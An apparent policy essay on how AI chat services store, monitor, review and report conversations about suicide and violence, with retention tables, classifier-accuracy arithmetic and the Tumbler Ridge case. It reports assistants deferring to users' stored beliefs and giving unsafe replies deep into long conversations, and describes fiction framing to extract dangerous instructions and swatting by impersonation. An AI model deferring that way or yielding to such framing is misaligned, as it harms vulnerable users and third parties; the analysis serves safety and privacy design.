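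Training seems to help. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small Qwen model's violations on the CIMemories test below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. Developers may have to repeat the test after every later change, since *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training on harmless data can make a model worse at judging what to share.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a risk unrelated to privacy, that a model will defer to a user's beliefs when they are stored in its memory. The median model did so in 97.8% of cases designed to elicit deference. They didn't test suicidal beliefs, but the result is a reason not to store a sentence like "The user feels his family would be better off without him" where the model will read it before every reply.

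Screening out sensitive sentences as the service saves them won't catch everything. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 cases in which no single conversation gives the secret away. For example, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory later shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. The researchers gave the model an ordinary task that didn't need the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts. With six different memory systems, the model stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it could read the full history, and never when it had no history. In case A, the assistant could combine the friend's name, mentioned this week, with the friend's street, mentioned in a birthday invitation last spring.

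*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could sometimes infer from a reply that a memory had been in the prompt, even when the reply never mentioned it. The safest way to keep a disclosure about suicide out of a cover letter is therefore to leave it out of the letter's prompt.

### Four designs, applied to case B

Without storage, the assistant keeps no record of the man's disclosure after the conversation ends, although the company still has its log. The disclosure won't surface when he asks for help with a cover letter, and someone who picks up his phone can't learn about it by asking what the assistant remembers. But if he returns the next night and asks how much of a painkiller is too much, the assistant has no access to what he said before. It can still ask whether he is safe, as it should with anyone who asks that question in a worrying way,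 but it is more likely to miss the risk if his question sounds routine.

An expiry date limits how long a fact can cause trouble. The service could delete his street when the conversation ends, since the assistant had no use for it, and keep the fact that he had pills within reach for a few weeks. This would keep old addresses and past crises out of conversations months later, but it wouldn't stop the memory from affecting the cover letter he writes tomorrow. The right period is also hard to choose, because a man who returns on day 31 may be in more danger than he was on day two.

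Asking for consent lets him decide, and Anthropic's setting for sensitive topics is a working example. But it is hard to choose when to ask. A question about data storage would be a bizarre interruption while he is deciding whether to take the pills, and his answer then would be weak evidence of what he wants. The assistant could ask near the end of the conversation, once he is calmer, whether he'd like it to remember any of this. Many people in his position would say no or just leave. Repeated questions would annoy others. Of the eight people who discussed case-by-case controls with Taheri and colleagues, four didn't want them and preferred to control where information could be used and for how long. Consent is still the right condition for ordinary memory, where remembering mainly serves the user's convenience.

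A separate safety record aims to let the assistant use crisis details to protect the user and for nothing else. OpenAI's safety summaries are the main example. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time that it hasn't specified, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For case B, the note might read, "On 3 December the user said he had pills within reach and had not decided whether to take them." It can omit his name and street. The model receives the note when he asks about painkillers, but not when he asks for a cover letter.

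This works only if something other than the model writing the reply controls when the record is opened. If every prompt includes the record with an instruction to ignore it, the record becomes ordinary memory, with the leaks that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured. Deciding when to open it is also difficult to automate. When Pulipaka and colleagues required a closer match between a memory and the new message, irrelevant leaks fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A classifier that looks for danger in the new message, instead of similar wording, should do better, though OpenAI has published no figures on how often its system opens a summary in the wrong conversation.

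The stronger objection is that the man has little say. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't turn off these safety uses, and they can carry over into a temporary chat. Reviewers gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If the system mistook a novelist's draft for a confession, the novelist could get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why. The summaries are meant to make replies safer, but they would also interest anyone deciding whether to report a user.

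For case B, a separate safety record with a short, published expiry date is still the best of the four options, as long as it leaves out his name and address and ordinary memory keeps nothing about the crisis unless he asks. He should be able to read the record and dispute it. Jarin and colleagues suggest a password or PIN for the most sensitive memories, which would also stop most people who pick up his phone from reading them. It would not stop a violent partner who can force the woman in case A to enter it, so the assistant should keep no record of where she is staying.

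## What the company stores and who can read it

Even if the woman in case A turned off the assistant's memory and deleted the conversation, the company's log might still contain the address of the flat, along with information about her that she never typed.

### What a log holds besides the words

Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. The user's device also automatically sends information including its name and operating system, the date and time of each request, and its IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). OpenAI uses the IP address to estimate the user's location. Users can also agree to share their exact GPS position with some features.

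These records can locate someone who has been careful about what they type. Even if the man in case B had never mentioned his street, his payment details might include a billing address, and police could ask his internet provider which customer was using his IP address.

Phone contacts are a less obvious problem for the woman in case A. When a user connects an address book, OpenAI checks which contacts already use its services and tells the user if others join later. If her partner has done this and still has her number, he may get a notice when she opens a new account. She may not want him to know the account exists, even though the notice wouldn't reveal where she is.

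Google's records for Gemini can include the steps the model worked through before it answered. On phones, they can also include contacts and logs of calls and messages, depending on the user's permissions.

### How long the companies keep it

The retention periods below apply to consumer accounts. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini. The figure for temporary chats in Claude comes from Anthropic's help page on incognito mode.

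| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and policy violations | Copies that human reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years |
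| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | 72 hours |
| Chat flagged for safety | May be longer if OpenAI bans the content or the account; no period given | Up to 2 years for the messages and 7 years for the safety scores | Up to 3 years if a person reviews it; otherwise no separate period |

OpenAI's entry for flagged chats is vague because its policy is vague. The sentence about banned content reads "we may retain that data for to protect our services", and is evidently missing some words after "for", perhaps the retention period. The May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) has the same gap.

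Anthropic gives exact retention periods for chats that its systems flag as breaking its usage policy. A threat like the one in case C would probably qualify, so the colleague's name could stay in Anthropic's records for two years without his knowledge. The man in case B has broken no rule by writing that he has pills beside him. It is unclear whether a flag from Anthropic's suicide classifier, which triggers the crisis banner, would start the two-year period.

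The companies may also use chats to train new models. OpenAI can train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic does so if the user allows it, and may then keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. None of the three trains on temporary chats. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy let the company train on flagged chats even if the user had opted out, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises such policies.

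Deleting a chat doesn't fully reverse this. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training but can't remove them from models it has already trained. OpenAI's 30-day limit doesn't cover copies it has already de-identified and separated from the account. That separation may do little to protect the man in case B, who typed his full name and street, unless OpenAI also removes those details from the text.

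Sending feedback can also extend how long a company keeps a chat. If a Gemini user has turned Keep Activity off but sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of the user's chats and may keep them for three years. Anthropic keeps the data attached to feedback for five years. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" because a reply about suicide was cold probably doesn't expect the click to affect how long the chat is stored.

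Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six American developers in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices. The researchers studied only the documents, so they could not check whether the companies followed their own policies. Several of the policies have since changed.

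### Who may read it

OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open users' chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It records every access. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, and Google gives similar advice. This advice is sensible for someone drafting a tax letter, but a person in a crisis can hardly follow it, because they have to disclose sensitive details, such as having pills, to get help with them.

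Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but as with de-identified training data, this doesn't remove names from the text. Reviewers who work on improving Gemini don't see temporary chats, though Google may still have people read them to protect users or the public.

On a work account, the employer may also be able to read the chats, because OpenAI lets administrators of business accounts access what their users write. If the user in case C is on his company's ChatGPT account, an administrator who knows both men could come across the message about the gun. The administrator might recognise a danger that an OpenAI reviewer would miss, or might just tell colleagues about it.

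### What users believe

In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Participants mistakenly believed that their chats had the same legal protection as conversations with a licensed therapist, and some named HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They also tended to take the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that someone was accountable for what happened to the information they shared.

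Kwesi and colleagues found that people undervalue emotional disclosures compared with financial details or their location, and named this "intangible vulnerability." A user who thinks this way might withhold a street name but freely describe a suicide plan. The company may already have the user's billing address and approximate location, but it can learn of the plan only from the user.

The 2024 interviews covered 21 people recruited online, so we can't tell from them how common these beliefs are. Still, some of the people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues who turned to AI because they were afraid to tell a professional may have chosen the less protected conversation.

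### The order to keep deleted chats

For part of 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days, including those that users had deleted, so even a user who had read its policy closely would have been wrong about deletion. The New York Times and other plaintiffs, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked the court to make the company preserve the conversations as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid consumer accounts, Team accounts and most business use of its models through the API, the interface that lets other software call them.

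OpenAI stored the chats separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. It fought the order, and its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it.

OpenAI, a party to the case, called the demand an overreach in its post. Courts issue such orders because a defendant that keeps deleting records may destroy evidence against itself. But due to this dispute about newspaper articles, someone who wrote about suicide in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next morning could not get it erased on the normal schedule.

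A later order in the copyright litigation required OpenAI to hand over chats as well as keep them. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports that the order covered 20 million de-identified logs, down from an initial figure of 120 million, and that it wasn't clear how thoroughly OpenAI had de-identified them.

OpenAI's published promise had always allowed longer storage for legal reasons, so the company had not broken it. The episode showed that a court can suspend a company's normal 30-day deletion period for millions of people at once. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, an option ordinary ChatGPT users did not have, were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their prompts or replies.

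OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 "in whole or in part". These routine figures don't show how much data the company erases, and a partial deletion could still leave behind the chat the user was worried about.

### Demands from governments

Police can also ask for a particular person's data. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, American authorities need a subpoena, court order or similar document for non-content data, such as a name, email address or payment record, and a warrant or its equivalent for what the user and the assistant wrote. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without any of these documents. Anthropic has a similar exception. Both companies say they normally notify the user.

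The companies count these requests every six months. The figures in brackets are the requests that led to disclosure, where the company gives them.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
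| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which lists only the requests received. Both non-content and content requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. They are still rare for a service with more than a billion users, and the 62 content disclosures in late 2025 involved 84 accounts. National security requests are reported separately because US law lets companies publish them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249.

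The emergency figures matter most for someone like the man in case B. If his sister told police that he was missing, they could make an emergency request for his recent IP addresses. OpenAI disclosed data in one of ten such cases in late 2025, but it gives no reasons for the other nine. Some of those requests may have come from impostors or from worried people without an account, and others may have involved someone in real danger.

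Police can also ask a company to preserve an account's data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI will do so for 90 days and extend that once by another 90. Anthropic received seven such requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. If a user deletes a chat while the data is being preserved, it may disappear from their screen but the company may still have a copy.

All these figures count requests, so they leave out cases where OpenAI reports a user to the police on its own initiative. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a company post of 30 October that reported more than 200 such referrals in three months. Content requests averaged 73 per quarter in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but a conversation may now be more likely to reach police because OpenAI sends it than because police ask for it. Some cases may appear in both totals,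 since officers who receive a referral can return with a warrant for the rest of the account.

OpenAI didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many involved a specific target or how many led to charges. It has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but hasn't committed to breaking down referrals by country.

Private parties can also seek user data, and the government reports don't cover their requests. OpenAI (2026) has a separate process for civil cases. It discloses only what the law permits and notifies the user first where it can. In a custody dispute, the partner in case A could try to obtain the woman's chats this way. A notice would give her a chance to object, provided it went to an email account he couldn't open.

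### How long is long enough

Short retention protects people because a company can't leak, hand over or preserve details it has already deleted. Deletion protects the woman in case A better than any promise to restrict access. It also limits what police can later learn about the man in case B, who did nothing wrong.

However, a very short retention period can leave investigators without evidence. Anthropic took four days to notify police of the threat to its chief executive, and a log kept for only 72 hours would have been deleted by then unless a flag had paused its deletion. In case C, the colleague might learn of the threat months later and want to show a court what the user wrote.

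Records can also protect the accused. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. Probably few of those bans involved a crisis, but enforcement at this scale evidently makes many mistakes. A user has little to appeal with unless the whole conversation is available. Rijo describes a Brazilian man who was arrested after OpenAI passed on information about him. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only what the man typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether the assistant encouraged him, so the company also has a reason to prefer that they not be kept.

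Anthropic's seven-year retention period for safety scores is harder to defend. A score reveals much less than a conversation, and old scores could help the company recognise someone who makes threats year after year. But the score may be kept for another five years after the messages are deleted, with no way to check it.

Under a better rule, the company would delete most chats quickly but pause deletion of a flagged chat until a reviewer has assessed it. If the reviewer finds no danger, the company should erase the flag and the score and return the chat to its normal deletion schedule. If it bans the user, it should keep the full conversation until the time for an appeal has passed. If it reports the user to police, it should keep both sides of the conversation until the case ends, in separate storage that few staff can open. Police who learn of a threat from another source can ask the company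 to preserve the relevant chats. This weakens the argument for keeping everyone's chats in case they are needed, although some requests would arrive after the chats had been deleted.

In case B there is no crime to investigate and no ban to appeal. If the man deletes the conversation the next morning, the company has little reason to keep his name and street for even 30 days, unless its backup systems need that long to erase them. But he, or his family if he died, would need the log to complain about how the assistant treated him, so the company should offer him a copy before deleting its own.

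## How conversations are flagged and reviewed

Whether anyone reads what the man in case B wrote depends first on software, because no company has enough staff to read a billion people's chats. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. In April 2026 OpenAI described a broader process, though most of the description concerns violence against other people.

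### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI monitors what users write and how they behave on the service. Its tools include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching can recognise a known illegal image but can't help in case C, where the software has to connect a new message about a gun with earlier complaints about a colleague.

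Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, give it low priority, find that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, or send it for more detailed review. OpenAI sensibly explains that staff do this because software can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing the intent. In case C, a reviewer who reads only the last message learns that a man has bought a gun. In earlier weeks he may have asked about deer season, which would suggest hunting, or about where his colleague parks, which would suggest a threat.

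The small share of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall risk using a set list of criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's description doesn't include the list, but for case C it might include whether the user has named a target, has a weapon and has been violent before.

The process can end in dismissal, a ban or, if the case meets the referral threshold, a report to the police. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A ban stops the assistant from helping with an attack, but it also means the company can no longer see what the user is planning. The man in case C could continue on another service.

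Software can also act before anyone has read the conversation. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't define the warning signs. Ending the chat is fast, but in case C it would stop the assistant while it was trying to calm the man down.

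In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for privacy, and described human review only for users planning to harm others. Reviewers now also check signs of acute distress on teen accounts linked to a parent's before the company notifies the parent. An adult like the man in case B may still get a crisis number without any staff reading his messages.

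### Who the reviewers are

OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies and protocols. They work in secure systems with limited access to user information and must keep what they read confidential. The company's April post doesn't cover how long the training lasts, which languages the reviewers read or how soon they open a flagged conversation. Speed matters a great deal in case B, because a careful assessment is little use if it comes two days after he takes the pills.

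OpenAI called its reviewers "a small team" in August 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, law professor Lior (2026) notes that even trained mental health professionals struggle to predict violence, and that the people who review flagged chats are not clinicians.

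The staff and contractors who read chats to improve OpenAI's models may see the same conversation. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked internal documents that these chats can include sensitive personal information. Someone grading a reply could therefore find a threat that the safety software missed. A company should give these readers a quick way to report such a threat to the safety team, because otherwise they intrude on the user's privacy without making anyone safer.

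### What Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose

Anthropic discloses that it uses a classifier to trigger Claude's crisis banner and that it keeps safety scores for flagged chats. It has published much less about the people who act on them, even though *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* counts two reports from the company to police within six weeks.

Google tells Gemini users that people may read chats to protect users or the public. According to Lior, a lawsuit claims that Google flagged one user's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. The user, Jonathan Gavalas, was a young man in Florida who killed himself in October 2025 after developing what his father's suit describes as a romantic attachment to Gemini.

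In 2017, Meta began using software on Facebook to find posts that suggested suicidal thoughts and send them to human reviewers. Other users could often see and report those posts too. They can't see or report a private chat with Meta AI, so the Facebook system is a poor guide to how well a company could screen chats.

In the Tumbler Ridge shooting and, if the allegation is right, the Gavalas case, the company's systems had already flagged the user. A more sensitive classifier would not have helped in either case unless the company had also responded differently to the flags.

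### Published accuracy figures

Two measures describe how well a detector works. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of dangerous conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. That score measures the model's replies and doesn't measure how many suicidal users the company's software detects. OpenAI did not publish its detection system's recall or precision at the time.

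Areias and colleagues tested a classifier, paired with a second model that checks its flags, on three kinds of material and reported the detection results.

| Test material | Dangerous cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts written by people | 88% | 2% |
| Single Reddit posts about mental health | 88% | 6% |
| Simulated conversations | 92% | 15% |

The rate of wrong flags was three times as high on the Reddit posts as on the general prompts. This makes sense because a safe post about depression looks much more like a suicidal one than a request for a recipe does. The rate rose further in the simulated conversations, which may be partly because they are longer and each message is another chance for the system to make a mistake.

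The system's precision was 92% in those conversations, about two-thirds of which were dangerous. If only 0.15% had been dangerous, precision would have fallen below 1%. Test designers have good reason to include many dangerous cases, since they would otherwise have too few to study, but this means that a precision figure from such a test does not apply to a real service.

Threats to others were harder to classify than self-harm. When the researchers counted a conversation as dangerous if at least one psychologist thought so, the system's precision for harm to others was 84%. When they required a majority, it fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm barely changed. This means that most of the psychologists disagreed with the label in almost half of the conversations the system flagged as threats to others. The psychologists were licensed and read complete transcripts, so company reviewers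 with less training and a long queue are unlikely to agree more often.

An outside test suggests that OpenAI's parent alerts may miss many cases. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, triggered only two alerts with 450 teen safety prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Two out of 450 is also not the share of necessary alerts that were sent unless every prompt should have triggered one, and some may have called only for a careful reply.

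Detection works better when a reviewer can confirm a flag by looking at the flagged material. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones. That roughly doubles its precision. An abusive image is itself evidence of the offence, but the message in case C proves only that someone typed it, so the reviewer has to guess what the sender will do next.

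### Long conversations

A system that reads each message separately may miss a danger that builds up slowly, while one that reads the whole conversation has to find a few telling sentences among hundreds of ordinary ones. Long conversations also create more chances for false positives. In the simulated conversations, the system that Areias and colleagues built wrongly flagged about 4% of safe messages. If such errors were independent, 56% of safe conversations with 20 user messages would contain at least one. The measured rate for whole conversations was only 15%, so the errors probably clustered in a few conversations.

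The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy as conversations grew longer, but only 47 of their conversations had 19 or more turns. In that group the system caught 86% of the threats to others, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 100%. Even these conversations were far shorter than Allan Brooks's month-long exchange with ChatGPT.

The psychologists often disagreed about when a conversation became dangerous. When more than one of them saw a risk, they placed its start at the same message in 61.3% of cases and more than one message apart in 25.4%. Experts therefore can't reliably identify the moment of danger that a company might want its software to flag.

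The assistant's replies can also get worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. Its classifiers had also sometimes let harmful replies through, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new training and safety summaries had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but only 16% for harm to others. It published no comparable figures for how often its monitoring flags such conversations.

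### The arithmetic of rare events

As a hypothetical example, suppose a service has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a classifier that correctly flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It would produce 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

Reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. If they keep 80% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, they escalate 72 planners and about 1,000 other people, so about 7% of the escalated cases are real. The classifier missed ten planners and the reviewers dismissed 18, so the process misses 28 in total. The next table changes one number at a time.

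| Change | Planners passed on | Others passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Classifier catches 99% of planners | 79 | 1,000 | 7.3% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.001% of others | 72 | 100 | 41.9% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Reviewers keep 95% of true cases | 86 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false cases | 72 | 100 | 41.9% |
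| Reviewers keep 5% of false cases | 72 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 users are planning attacks | 720 | 1,000 | 41.9% |
| 10 users are planning attacks | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. The odds that an escalated case is real are the ratio of planners to other users, multiplied by the classifier's catch rate over its false-flag rate, multiplied by the same ratio for the reviewers:

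(100 ÷ 1,000,000,000) × (0.9 ÷ 0.0001) × (0.8 ÷ 0.01) = 0.072

That is about seven real cases for every hundred false ones. The classifier already catches 90% of real cases, so its catch rate can't rise by much, but its false-flag rate could fall tenfold or more. Reducing false flags is therefore the better way to protect innocent users. It doesn't help catch the 28 planners the classifier misses, though, and a company that reduces false flags by setting a stricter cut-off will usually miss more planners.

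A tenfold improvement in either the classifier or the reviewers has the same effect on the final share, but only a better classifier reduces the amount of reading. Reviewers read about 10,000 conversations with the better classifier, compared with 100,000 with the original one. At ten minutes each, reading 100,000 conversations would take more than 400 people a full week.

The example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. Conversations that a classifier wrongly flags often look dangerous, and a tired reviewer may misjudge them for the same reason, so keeping only 1% of false cases would take considerable skill. A case counts as "false" here if the user isn't planning an attack, but some of those 1,000 people may have made criminal threats or may need help for other reasons.

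Suicidal planning is far more common than planning an attack, so more of the same hypothetical classifier's flags would be right. If 0.15% of the billion users show signs of it, the classifier would correctly flag 1.35 million of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 other people, making about 93% of flags right. But no team could read 1.45 million conversations a week. This favours an automatic response such as a crisis banner, which does little harm when a flag is wrong.

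Nobody outside OpenAI can tell where its real system falls in the table. Rijo notes that the company didn't disclose how many users or conversations its police referrals came from. It also hasn't said how many of those referrals were false alarms.

### What misleads a reviewer

Fiction is the most familiar problem. A novelist may write a murderer's thoughts in the first person for weeks without telling ChatGPT that it's a novel. Other people falsely call a request for dangerous instructions a story because they know this may help them get an answer. A reviewer can look for a plot, or for real names and places that a story wouldn't need. The colleague's full name in case C would count against a claim that the user was writing a thriller, but wouldn't disprove it, because some people base characters on colleagues.

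Recognizing a joke or venting often requires knowing the speaker. "I'll kill him if he microwaves fish again" is obviously a complaint, but "I swear I'm going to end him" could be either a complaint or a plan. A reviewer who reads earlier chats may find that the user often threatens people and never acts on it. But reading those chats also exposes more of the user's private life, so reviewers should look first at conversations about the same person or weapon and leave the rest closed.

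A victim who quotes a threat can be mistaken for the person who made it. If the woman in case A pastes in her partner's message, "I'll find you and burn the place down", and then asks whether to take it to the police, a classifier that scores only the pasted words would flag her for violence. A hurried reviewer might then ban her just when she needs the assistant. The software should show reviewers the user's own request alongside any pasted text.

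Translation is another source of error. Spanish speakers may say "te mato" ("I'll kill you") to a friend who is late, and a literal translation loses the tone. Translation can also make a slang threat sound harmless. Reviewers should see the original text, and someone who speaks the language should read it before the company takes any serious step. The psychologists who rated conversations for Areias and colleagues were all based in the United States, so their judgements are little help with threats in Lagos or São Paulo.

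### False names and other people's addresses

Someone can also deceive reviewers deliberately. In swatting, a person makes a false report of violence to send armed police to a victim's home. An attacker could do this indirectly through an AI assistant. He opens an account in the victim's name, writes, posing as the victim, that he is about to shoot his family, gives the victim's address and waits for the company to alert the police. He never has to speak to an emergency operator. The details may all be consistent because he chose them. He might also log in to the victim's real account, so that the name and payment details support the lie.

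Companies already hold some information that could expose such a fraud, and could ask for more. Each check has limits and a privacy cost.

| Check | What it can support | How it can fail | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate location from the IP address | That the user is in the stated region | The user may hide it, or the attacker may live nearby | Low, because the company already has it |
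| Billing name and address | That the account holder matches the stated identity | Free accounts have none, and other people may use the account | Moderate, because it links the words to a legal identity |
| Older conversations | That the user has described the same home, job or family before | A new account has no history, and a shared one mixes people | High, because a reviewer reads unrelated private matters |
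| Code sent to a phone | That the user controls the number | The phone may belong to someone else | Moderate, because the company gains a lasting identifier |
| Precise location from the phone | That the device is at the stated address | The user may refuse or fake it | High, because it can reveal a hiding place |
| Identity document with a live photo | That the user is the named person | It can't confirm the threat or the current location | Very high, because it involves documents and facial data |

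According to Bot Mutiny, adults whom OpenAI's age-prediction system has wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company that checks identity. This works for someone who wants a restriction lifted and can spend an hour on it, but it would be a bad fit for case B. Asking the man for a passport while he has pills beside him would delay help, and he would probably close the app.

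A company can get most of the benefit from the first two checks without showing a reviewer the underlying records. Software could compare the stated address with the billing address and the approximate location, then report "match", "mismatch" or "no data" for each. If a new free account gives a London address and connects from another continent, the reviewer has good reason to suspect swatting. But the user could also be a frightened person whose VPN hides their real location, so a mismatch shouldn't end the assessment. A match doesn't prove the user's identity either, since a violent partner or a flatmate would often pass both checks. Reviewers should therefore label a typed name "stated by the user" until something outside the conversation supports it, and keep that label when they pass the case to someone else.

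## When a company reports a user to the police

When a reviewer finds a conversation alarming, the company can ban the user, tell the police, do both or do neither. In the case that now dominates public debate, OpenAI banned the user and told nobody.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to involve the police, then closed the account without making a report. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for reporting to the police.

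OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about how the company reached that decision. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police before management decided against it. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that survivors and victims' families allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint names the team's head "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand.

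Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the decision. He also denied that public relations played any role. The statements Bond quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a report.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

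Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa two weeks after the killings. In O'Leary's letter of 26 February, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and crisis resources suited to the user's region. O'Leary also wrote that under its newer criteria the company would have reported the account it closed in June 2025. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in a letter to its local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The province has since sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before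 Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

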